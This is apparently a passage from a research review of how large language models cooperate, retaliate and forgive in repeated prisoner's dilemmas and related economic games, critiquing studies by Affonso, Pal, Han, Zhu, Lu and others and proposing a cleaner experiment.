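| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |

The two Gemini 3 models in the table played 117 matches in total and never cooperated in round 10, the final round. GPT-4.1 cooperated in that round in 1 of 68 matches. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 41 of 72, one more than in round 9, so the end of the game made no visible difference to how often it cooperated.

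Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls in between, cooperating in 53 of its 87 matches in round 9 and 28 in round 10. Its overall cooperation rate doesn't show this drop, since it is only 2.5 percentage points below Opus 4.6's. Affonso writes in the abstract that Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57% cooperation in the final round, but that figure describes only three of the four models. The average for all four is 51%.

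He also compares the 57% with the rate for people, who typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. This comparison favors the Claude models because people in those experiments played other people, many of whom defect as the end approaches. The frontier models played only scripts, most of which keep cooperating to the end with a player who cooperates.

The figures pool several games, and in some of them, defecting in the last round isn't the selfish choice. In the commons dilemma, everyone gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70 units, so a player who expects the other to take 35 does best by also taking 35. But such games are unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, because if they made up much of the pool, Gemini's rate would probably not be exactly zero.

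### What kind of cooperation survives to the end?

Affonso calls a model's cooperation "terminal-value" if it exceeds 50% in round 10, and "strategic" if it exceeds 50% in round 9 but falls below 10% in round 10. A third type of model cooperates less than 20% of the time throughout. Three of the nine models in the table (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) fit none of these types.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of defections, about 8 times in all. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake, as the first label suggests Opus 4.6 does, would cooperate with defectors more often. Most of its 41 cooperative moves in the final round followed cooperation by the opponent. Even if all 8 exceptions came in that round, the number would be 33, and if they were spread evenly over the match, it would be about 40. The same calculation gives at least 33 of 40 for Opus 4.5 and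 44 of 53 for Sonnet 4.6.

So a tendency to return cooperation persists to the end. Opus cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves over the whole match. At that rate, it would cooperate in 56.9% of matches in round 10 if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. That share is plausible, since Opus itself cooperated in 56% of matches in round 9. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100% of the time with the always-cooperate script in the standard prisoner's dilemma, so they must have cooperated in the last round too.

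A partner that cooperates until the end can expect Opus to do the same, which is evidence against payoff optimisation. It isn't evidence of forgiveness, because Opus can be expected to defect in round 10 if its partner defects in round 9, even though retaliating can no longer change the partner's behaviour. Defecting in round 10 is also the selfish choice, so we can't tell from the last round whether Opus retaliates out of self-interest or a disposition to reciprocate.

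Defecting in round 10 doesn't require backward induction, so Affonso's caveat that these models may not be inclined to use it is a weak explanation for that round. A more serious possibility is that the models didn't treat points as the goal. He describes a prompt that gave the rules, the history and a request for a move, but no instruction to maximise anything.

Pal and colleagues tested a stated goal by adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt for a game of "several rounds". Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had mostly cooperated without that sentence, defected almost all the time with it. Llama 3.3 70B switched to grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a randomised form of win-stay-lose-shift. Constant defection scores poorly against a partner that reciprocates, so the three defectors still weren't good at maximising points. But because adding the goal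 changed their behaviour, their earlier cooperation probably wasn't an attempt to maximise points.

### Does Gemini protect a reputation?

Affonso explains Gemini 3's sudden defection in round 10, the final round, using a model by Kreps and colleagues. In that model, a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat because a single defection would end its partner's cooperation. In Affonso's account, Gemini likewise builds trust by cooperating and then exploits it.

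That model doesn't explain the cooperation in round 9. The imitator's partner is also selfish and will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so the imitator has no reason to protect its reputation in round 9 and should defect then.

Gemini's play fits the position of the partner better, because the partner thinks the other side might really be playing tit-for-tat. Suppose that a player in round 9 believes this with probability r, and otherwise expects defection in both remaining rounds. With the usual payoffs, it can compare two plans:

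| Plan for rounds 9 and 10 | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating in round 9 gains 2 points with probability r and loses 1 otherwise, so it raises the expected score when r is above 1/3. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, it is reasonable to believe that r is that high. Gemini 3 Pro's moves against cooperative opponents are therefore consistent with optimising its payoff, even if it isn't managing its own reputation.

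The much simpler rule of returning cooperation until the last round and then defecting fits equally well. Affonso writes that the Gemini models "have internalised the game-theoretic logic of finite repetition", but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of matches in both round 8 and round 9. If it had been reasoning backwards from the end, some of the last-round defection should have spread to round 9.

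The models' explanations are weak evidence of why they cooperate or defect. Gemini's explanations often mention "trust" and "reputation" until round 9, then shift to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But a model that is about to defect will use the word "defect" whatever its reason for defecting. Claude's explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10, but these words may not show what led to its choice either.

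### Asking directly for the move after a betrayal

Pal and colleagues came closest to testing how incentives affect forgiveness. They told a model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, rather than waiting for a betrayal to happen in play. They did this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes, then repeated the procedure with different stopping probabilities and payoffs. They chose settings that make the models' answers fairly predictable, so 50 identical answers are much weaker evidence than 50 separate matches would be.

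In the basic version, with the usual payoffs and "several rounds", four of the five models always defected after a betrayal, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50. The models differed more in how often they tried to restore cooperation after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, Llama did so 28 times out of 50, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 times, and GPT-4o never.

Pal and colleagues call Claude's strategy Forgiver, a name from the game theory literature. Forgiver defects once after a betrayal and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did in the meantime. Because of that one defection, its post-betrayal cooperation is 0%.

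#### Changing the chance that the game ends

An optimiser should become less forgiving as the game becomes more likely to end. In the earlier comparison between forgiving and defecting for good, forgiving is worthwhile at a 1% stopping probability if the chance that the betrayal was a slip is above 1/197, but it is never worthwhile at a 50% stopping probability.

Four of the models could hardly show this pattern because they never forgave a betrayal, so their forgiveness rate was already zero and couldn't fall. They may still have been optimising, since a shrewd selfish player often retaliates once before reconciling.

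Llama's forgiveness rate fell from 26% to zero when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, even one of 1%. A game with a 1% stopping probability lasts 100 rounds on average, which is surely longer than the "several rounds" in the prompt without one. An agent maximising its payoff should have become more willing to forgive, if anything, so a lower payoff from cooperating doesn't explain the fall.

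Claude and Llama played the same way at every stopping probability from 1% to 50%, and both always cooperated after mutual cooperation. At 50%, continuing to cooperate maximises points only if the model is certain that its opponent plays grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection gains 2 points and loses an expected 1.5.

As the stopping probability rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after mutual defection and after betraying its opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the stopping probability in their tournaments, but the opponents changed too, so Pal and colleagues' design better isolates the effect of the stopping probability.

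#### Changing the cost of cooperation

In the payoff experiments described earlier, mutual cooperation always earns 10 and mutual defection earns x. An optimiser should cooperate less as x rises.

Most of the models cooperated less as x rose. Gemini and GPT-4o switched from win-stay-lose-shift to forms of grim trigger, so they stopped returning to cooperation after mutual defection. GPT-5 went from Forgiver to almost constant defection. Llama also cooperated less after mutual defection, but its rate of cooperation after a betrayal rose and fell irregularly.

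Claude used Forgiver at every value of x below 10, which is hard to explain as payoff optimisation at either end of that range. At x = 9, mutual defection earns each player 9 points and mutual cooperation earns only 10. If Claude cooperates after mutual defection and the opponent defects again, Claude gives up 9 points. Even if the opponent then copies its cooperation, Claude gains only 1 point a round, so it needs nine more rounds to recover the loss.

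At x = 0, a player's move has no effect on its own points in that round. Claude still retaliated after a betrayal, although it could gain from this only if it changed how the opponent played later. That fits a disposition to reciprocate even when defecting earns no extra points.

#### Ten rounds exactly

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other and themselves for ten rounds, a total of 15 pairings. When the prompt specified "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, and the other four models never defected.

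Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama cooperated in round 10, when a payoff optimiser would have defected. This is evidence that they were not optimising their payoffs. But no player defected before round 10, so the experiment did not test whether the models forgive betrayal.

The results also differ from Affonso's, which makes it risky to generalise about a model. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round here but in only 19.9% of rounds in his experiments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round here, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, never cooperated in the last round in his. The Gemini difference could be a change between generations, but the Llama difference must come from the prompts, the opponents or the model settings, because the model is the same.

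### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how a selfish optimiser plays. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this to test five commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself and was told the number of rounds.

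The game was a prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation, and the players had to minimise their penalties. The first number in each cell is the row player's penalty.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player defects | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

Han and colleagues multiplied all of these by a factor λ, which took ten values from 0.01 to 1,000.

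To see why λ shouldn't matter, take the earlier choice between forgiving a betrayal and defecting to the end, with n rounds left. If the betrayal was a slip by a tit-for-tat player, forgiving saves λ(4n − 6) in penalties. If the opponent will always defect, it costs an extra 4λ. With probability q of a slip, forgiving is better when

qλ(4n − 6) > (1 − q)4λ.

The λ cancels, leaving q > 2/(2n − 1). With five rounds left, the threshold is 2/9 whether the largest penalty is 0.1 or 10,000. It also cancels in every other comparison of expected totals, so a risk-neutral player, who cares only about those totals, should make the same choices at every scale. A risk-averse player might reasonably become more cautious when the stakes are large, but would treat very small gambles almost as a risk-neutral player would. Risk aversion therefore wouldn't explain large changes in behavior when the stakes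 are very small.

That is where the largest changes occurred. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

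Even if scale had no effect, the highest of ten rates would differ from the lowest by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. All five observed differences were larger than chance could plausibly explain.

Raising the stakes affected the models differently. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the stakes rose, then levelled off, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. Averaging over the five models reduces the gap between the lowest and highest cooperation rates to 15.4 percentage points, because some of the changes cancel out.

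#### Languages and personas

The experiment used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. The wording of the prompts, rather than the language itself, may explain these differences. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so their instructions were contradictory.

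Each prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more with the "selfish" prompt. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the "cooperative" prompt, and the choice of prompt made little difference for GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the "selfish" prompt at every scale. Qwen's gap was 91 points at the smallest scales and 68 at the others.

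This pattern is too strange to be a calculation of self-interest. One possible reason is that models may take a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation to be one who cooperates with the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect changes with scale. Han and colleagues suggest that small decimals may also matter, since they are rare as payoffs and models break them into text units differently. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

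None of the five models simply minimised its expected penalties. But this doesn't establish that they have a stable disposition to cooperate, since such a disposition shouldn't depend on whether a penalty is 0.06 or 6.

#### Strategies, or repeating the last move

Han and colleagues compared each sequence of ten moves with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They describe the results as resemblances because most sequences matched none of the four exactly. A classifier assigned about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels to sequences that fit no strategy exactly.

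Subject to that caveat, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok resembled always defect at small stakes and moved towards always cooperate as the stakes grew. Gemini moved away from always cooperate and towards the two conditional strategies. Payoff scale therefore affected the pattern of the models' moves as well as how often they cooperated.

The most relevant result for betrayal concerns what the models reacted to. Using the earlier notation, where p_CD is the probability of cooperating after a betrayal, two averages summarise a model's play:

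reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]

persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)].

Reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and persistence is how much more often it cooperates after cooperating itself. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only modestly for Claude. Qwen's reciprocity was negative.

A third explanation for cooperation after betrayal is that the model tends to repeat its last move. Having cooperated in the round when it was betrayed, it would cooperate again even if it were not trying to restore cooperation or disposed to forgive. A model with this tendency would also keep defecting after mutual defection, which a forgiving model might not do.

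Han and colleagues probably overestimate persistence, however, because they pool the personas when they estimate these probabilities for each combination of model, scale and language. Suppose that half of the players always cooperate and half always defect because of the persona in their prompt. Every player who cooperated in one round would also cooperate in the next, so measured persistence would be 100% even if no player's previous move had any influence. Estimating the probabilities separately for each persona would give a fairer measure.

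### Caring less about the future

The discount factor, γ, measures how much a player values later points. At γ = 0.5, a point in the next round is worth half a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth a quarter. For a selfish player, γ works like the probability that the game continues.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, varied γ in a donation game. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. Each then takes the other role with a new partner. No pair meets twice, so nobody can repay or punish a partner directly, but the recipient can post a public message about what the donor did. Zhu and colleagues told the models that they were self-interested and that the game had no fixed end.

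Suppose everyone helps donors with a clean record and refuses all others forever. A donor who gives loses 1 now, receives 5 in the next round, loses 1 in the round after, and so on. Each pair of rounds is worth −1 + 5γ to the donor, compared with 0 for a player everyone refuses. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if γ is at least 1/5. Zhu and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Only 0.1 is below the threshold, so a selfish optimiser should stop giving at that value.

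| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 69% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 99% | 36% |

The first three models behaved much as an optimiser would. DeepSeek's chat mode also changed where an optimiser would, with cooperation rising from 27% at 0.1 to 90% at 0.5, then only to 94% at 0.99. In one published explanation at 0.1, DeepSeek's reasoning mode defected because the immediate gain of 1 point outweighed the discounted damage to its reputation.

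GPT-4o mini gave every time at 0.1, even though each donation had a negative expected payoff, and still gave 36% of the time when no one could learn about it. It was also the best candidate for a forgiving model in Affonso's data. The changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Kimi K2 are not clearly distinguishable from chance. Each condition had only five runs, and the standard errors are 25 and 22 percentage points for Gemini's two rates and 14 and 16 for Kimi's.

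This is the strongest evidence here that some models can adjust their cooperation to its payoff, but the prompts helped them do it. The standard prompt told the models to be self-interested and gave them information about the game's equilibria. Removing this information made some weaker models cooperate less, though Zhu and colleagues don't consider it the main cause of cooperation. The same models might not consider future payoffs as carefully with a prompt like Affonso's, which gives them no goal.

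The experiment also has little bearing on forgiveness, because a donor who refuses to help a player with a bad record is reacting to how that player treated someone else.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments varies the payoffs, the horizon and the opponent together while holding the betrayal fixed. Pal and colleagues do part of this. They ask for the move after a betrayal and change the horizon and payoffs one at a time, but they don't say what kind of opponent the model faces, and four of their five models never forgave.

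A fuller version could use a program that defects in only one round of a ten-round match. The experimenter would choose that round and the payoffs, and would tell the model either that the program copies the model's moves but sometimes makes mistakes, or that it ignores the model's moves. Mentioning mistakes should also help with models that never cooperate again after a betrayal, since it made GPT-4 more likely to resume cooperation in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

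The four explanations then predict different responses in the round after the betrayal:

| Change | Payoff optimiser | Disposed to forgive | Disposed to reciprocate | Repeats its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal in round 9 instead of round 5 | Stops forgiving | Still forgives | Retaliates in both | Cooperates in both |
| Mutual defection pays almost as much as mutual cooperation | Forgives less | Still forgives | Retaliates | Cooperates |
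| Opponent ignores the model's moves | Stops forgiving | Still forgives | Retaliates | Cooperates |
| All payoffs multiplied by 100 | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The last row is a control for the others. If multiplying the payoffs by 100 changes a model's response, a different response in the second row might also come from the size of the numbers rather than the incentives.

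Two further comparisons would separate explanations that predict the same move. A reciprocator and an optimiser that tests its opponent before reconciling will both defect in the round after a betrayal. If the program betrays the model in round 8 and cooperates in round 9, the reciprocator will cooperate in round 10, but the optimiser will defect. Similarly, a forgiving model and one that repeats its own previous move will behave alike until both players have defected. After that, the forgiving model may try cooperating again, while the repeating model will keep defecting.

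Such an experiment would be affordable. Three payoff tables, three horizons and three descriptions of the opponent make 27 combinations. About 100 matches in each would usually be enough to detect a rise in forgiveness from 10% to 25% between any two combinations. At the roughly $0.15 a match that Affonso paid for Claude Opus 4.6, the 2,700 matches would cost a little over $400.

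## Does concern for the other player explain the cooperation?

The selfish player in the earlier calculations maximises only its own points. A player can also maximise something broader, such as its own points minus a penalty for unfair outcomes. This player falls between a selfish optimiser and one with a fixed habit of cooperating, because it gives up points for the other player's sake, but only when the loss is small enough.

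Economists call motives such as concern for the other player social preferences. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated these preferences for GPT-4o from its choices in three short games. In one of the games, the model has to choose how it would respond to a defection.

### A utility function with fairness in it

Lu and colleagues used a function that the economists Van Leeuwen and Alger had already fitted to people's choices. In words, a player's utility is

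(1 − κ) × expected own points
+ κ × expected own points if the other player used the same strategy
− α × expected number of points behind the other player
− β × expected number of points ahead of the other player.

The weight α measures envy, and β measures guilt. The weight κ measures what Lu and colleagues call Kantian morality, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If all three weights are zero, the player is selfish.

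The game relevant to betrayal is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one version, each player gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10.

This calculation assumes that the first player has cooperated, and it leaves out the moral term for now. If the second player also cooperates, both get 65 and neither is ahead, so its utility is 65. If it defects, it gets 90 but finishes 80 points ahead, so its utility is 90 − 80β. Cooperating gives it more utility when β is above 25/80, or about 0.31.

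Now suppose the first player has defected. If the second player cooperates, it earns 10 points and ends up 80 behind, which is worth 10 − 80α. Defecting is worth 25. Guilt no longer matters, because the second player can't get ahead, and envy makes cooperating less attractive. The second player would forgive only if its α were below −0.19, meaning that it liked being behind. So a strong sense of fairness can justify returning cooperation even when that means giving up many points, but it gives no reason to forgive a defection.

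Other kinds of concern can explain the cooperation. A player that wanted the highest combined score would forgive the defection and keep cooperating, because the two players score 100 in total (90 + 10) when only one defects and 50 (25 + 25) when both do.

| Motive | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | Defect | Defect |
| Own points, with strong guilt | Cooperate | Defect |
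| Both players' combined points | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Fixed habit of cooperating | Cooperate | Cooperate |

### How GPT-4o replies to a known defection

A player's reply to a defection is an unusually clear test of whether it is maximising its own payoff. The second player knows what the first has done and the game ends with its reply, so forgiving the defection can't restore cooperation or earn it anything. A player that forgives gives up between 5 and 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

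The test only approximates betrayal, because the second player hasn't cooperated before the first defects. The defection was also hypothetical, since Lu and colleagues asked the model for all its answers at once: what it would do as first player, how it would reply to cooperation and to defection, and what it thought other participants would do. They ran six versions of the payoffs 50 times each, with every scenario in a new conversation. In the main prompt, they told the model to choose what it thought would maximise its points.

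The table shows average cooperation rates. The human figures come from Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment with 112 people.

| Player | As first player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, main prompt | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, instructions written for people | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, "purely self-interested" prompt | 66% | 100% | 34% |
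| o3-mini | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 1% | 0% |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost exactly as selfish optimisers would. GPT-4o, by contrast, nearly always returned cooperation, even though doing so earned it 5 to 45 fewer points.

Whether GPT-4o forgives depends on the wording of the prompt. With the instructions originally given to people, it cooperated after 95% of defections. With the main prompt, which adapts those instructions for language models, it cooperated after only 2%, less often than people did. Lu and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change, which may be fair for the model's replies to cooperation but not for its replies to defection. Anyone citing the paper as evidence that GPT-4o forgives defectors would need to specify the prompt.

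The format of the answers may explain part of this. The model had to write 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so a model that wrote 1 every time would look like an unconditional cooperator. The main prompt also included two sample answers, which began 1|1|0 and 0|1|1, and GPT-4o usually answered that prompt with the first sample.

GPT-4o's results under the prompt to be purely self-interested make it look more likely that the model was copying the sample answers. The prompt raised cooperation after a defection from 2% to 34%, which self-interest doesn't explain, but a model that copied the first sample 66% of the time and the second 34% of the time would produce exactly the averages in the table. Copying can't explain all the results, because the fit is looser for the individual payoff versions, and o3-mini and o4-mini did not copy the samples. Repeating the experiment with different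 sample answers would show how much they matter.

### Does GPT-4o respond to the price of cooperation?

Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is largely insensitive to payoffs and may be applying a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. People in the same games cooperated more when they gave up less by doing so. For each version, the next table gives the lowest β at which returning cooperation is worthwhile, calculated as above, and how often people and GPT-4o (with the main prompt) returned it.

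| Lone defector, mutual cooperation, lone cooperator | Lowest β | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |
| 90, 75, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 90, 55, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 90, 45, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |

People also forgave more often when they gave up fewer points by doing so. They cooperated after 10% to 13% of defections when forgiving meant giving up 5 points, 4% to 6% when it meant giving up 10, 3% for 15 and 1% for 20.

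But GPT-4o's steady cooperation doesn't show that it was following a fixed rule. A player with a β of 0.6 would also return cooperation in all six versions, because none requires a large enough sacrifice to make it defect. GPT-4o's one lower rate, 90%, came in the version that requires the largest sacrifice. When Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $50 and then $5,000, its rate was again lowest in that version, at 80% for $50 and 90% for $5,000. To tell guilt from a fixed rule, they would need a version that requires a still larger sacrifice. For example, if mutual cooperation gave each player 35 points, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10, a player with a β of 0.6 should defect.

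They then estimated the weights that best fit the choices in all three games:

| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy, α | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Guilt, β | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian morality, κ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Noise, λ | 1.77 | 7.19 |

The last parameter measures how erratically a player departs from the utility function, and a lower value means more predictable choices.

GPT-4o's parameter values, taken at face value, imply a strong aversion to getting ahead of the other player and very little aversion to falling behind. In the worked example, defecting on a cooperator would be worth 90 − 80 × 0.61, or about 41, which is less than the 65 from cooperating, so GPT-4o should cooperate. With the human value of β, defecting would be worth about 71, but the moral term brings the two options close to a tie.

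Strong guilt could also explain cooperation in the final round of a repeated game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and GPT-4o's values of α and β, a player should cooperate in the last round if it thinks its partner is more than about 53% likely to cooperate, and defect otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly at the end of its matches in Affonso's study, cooperating mostly with partners that had just cooperated. A model can therefore give up points for fairness through the last round and still not forgive a betrayal.

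Lu and colleagues warn that the parameters only summarise behaviour and don't reveal the model's real preferences. GPT-4o's beliefs about other participants support that caution. It predicted that 67% would return cooperation and 33% would cooperate after a defection, although its own rates were 98% and 2%. The parameters also apply to only one prompt. When GPT-4o was given the human instructions, it forgave 95% of defections, and α would have to be negative to fit that rate.

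### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They made a "rational" version with all three utility weights at zero and a "moral" version with κ at 0.5 and the other two at zero. They trained each version on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Every example included a step-by-step calculation and the strategy that maximised that version's utility function.

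The rational version always defected as second player. With five of the six sets of payoffs, the moral version always cooperated when the first player had cooperated and never did when the first player had defected.

The sixth version, in which mutual cooperation gives each player only 45 points, shows how a moral rule can lead to forgiveness. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10, an average of 50. A player who is equally likely to take either role, and who asks what would happen if everyone played alike, should therefore prefer this lopsided outcome to mutual cooperation. One strategy that can produce it is to defect as first player and cooperate after a defection. With the beliefs used in training, that is the best strategy for the moral version, though only by a fraction of a point.

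The moral version cooperated after 38% of defections in this game. When Lu and colleagues removed the cues about its identity from the prompt, it cooperated after every defection and never after cooperation. But this reason to forgive applies only to a player that would itself have defected first, because if everyone followed a rule of cooperating first, nobody would ever have to reply to a defection.

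The training carried over poorly to the other two games. In the trust game, the second player can return some of the money that the first invested or keep it all. The rational version returned money 55% of the time, although a selfish player never would. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. The rational version always rejected the most unequal offer, although accepting it would have paid slightly more. A player that maximised the same utility function in every game would not behave this way, so the training seems to have taught GPT-4o how a selfish player answers in one game.

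The fine-tuned models also provide a rough check on the fitted parameters. The rational version's training examples assumed that β and κ were both zero, but the fit gave a β of 0.22 and a κ of 0.17. Imperfect training may explain the gap, or the method may not separate the motives well. Lu and colleagues note that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects others to behave as it does.

### A betrayal and an apology

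Fixed weights can't easily describe a player that cooperates, retaliates and then makes peace. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, let the weights change from round to round. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, played a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first earns

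π₁ = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

Two selfish firms would produce 5 each in a single round and earn 25 each. If both cut output to 3.75, they earn about 28 each, but each is then tempted to produce more. Yao and colleagues describe the first firm as maximising

V₁ = π₁ + θπ₂ − (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)²,

where θ is its trust, or the weight it puts on the other firm's profit, and γ is its inequity aversion. The second label is loose, since the penalty depends on the difference in output, not in profit. At the maximum,

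15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

After five rounds, each agent's output had reached 3.75. Yao and colleagues then set the opponent's output themselves. They raised it to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and cut it to 2.5 in the next round as an apology.

| Round | Opponent's output | Agent's output | Reported θ | Reported γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, betrayal | 5.625 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
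| 7, apology | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the betrayal destroyed trust and led to punishment, and that the apology restored cooperation. The paper lists the betrayal and the retaliation under the same round, although the two sides are supposed to move at the same time, so it's unclear when the agent learned about the betrayal.

The agent cooperated again only after the opponent made a generous move, which is reciprocity rather than forgiveness. Its retaliation was mild. The most profitable reply to an output of 5.625 is about 4.7, so the agent earned only about 0.1 points less by producing 5. A selfish player that expected both firms to return to their usual output of 5 would have made the same choice.

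The larger problem is that each round gives only one equation for two unknowns, trust (θ) and inequity aversion (γ). For the betrayal round, that equation is γ = 1 + 9θ, which holds for zero trust with an inequity aversion of 1 and also for full trust with an inequity aversion of 10. Yao and colleagues get their answer by assuming that trust had fallen to zero, so the calculation can't be evidence that it did.

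The values for the apology round don't fit the equation. If θ is 1, γ is 0 and the opponent produces 2.5, the agent should produce 5. It produced 3.75, which would require a θ of 2 with γ still at 0. The reported values fit the equation only if the agent expected the opponent to produce 3.75.

Weights that are adjusted to fit each new move redescribe the behaviour in economic terms. They would help explain it if they predicted moves that weren't used to fit them. Yao and colleagues propose rules for how the weights should change, but they derived those rules from the same agents' reasoning and moves. One rule also limits trust to the share of rounds remaining. In round 7 of a ten-round match, trust could therefore be at most 0.4, and lower after a betrayal, but Yao and colleagues report full trust.

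The prompt may explain the pattern more simply. The paper's example of a cooperative prompt, written for a different game, includes advice to match an opponent that cooperates and punish one that exploits the agent. An agent given the same advice in the Cournot game would be following instructions when it retaliated and then made peace.

### Expecting the other player to think alike

A model might cooperate without caring about the other player if it expects both of them to make the same choice. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may well reason alike, so a model could treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, this isn't a reason to cooperate, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

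Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability c and the opposite move otherwise. Cooperating earns 3c on average, and defecting earns c + 5(1 − c). Cooperating therefore earns more when c is above 5/7, or about 71%.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) is the largest test of this idea, covering over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. It found that models sometimes seem to favour copies of themselves, but that this depends on whether they expect the other player's choices to match their own, not on who the other player is. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. The models also responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, perhaps because either cooperating or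 defecting can look rational depending on the correlation a model expects.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the expected correlation in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model but GPT-4o defected almost every time, consistent with Tewolde and colleagues' findings in CoopEval. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score increased further.

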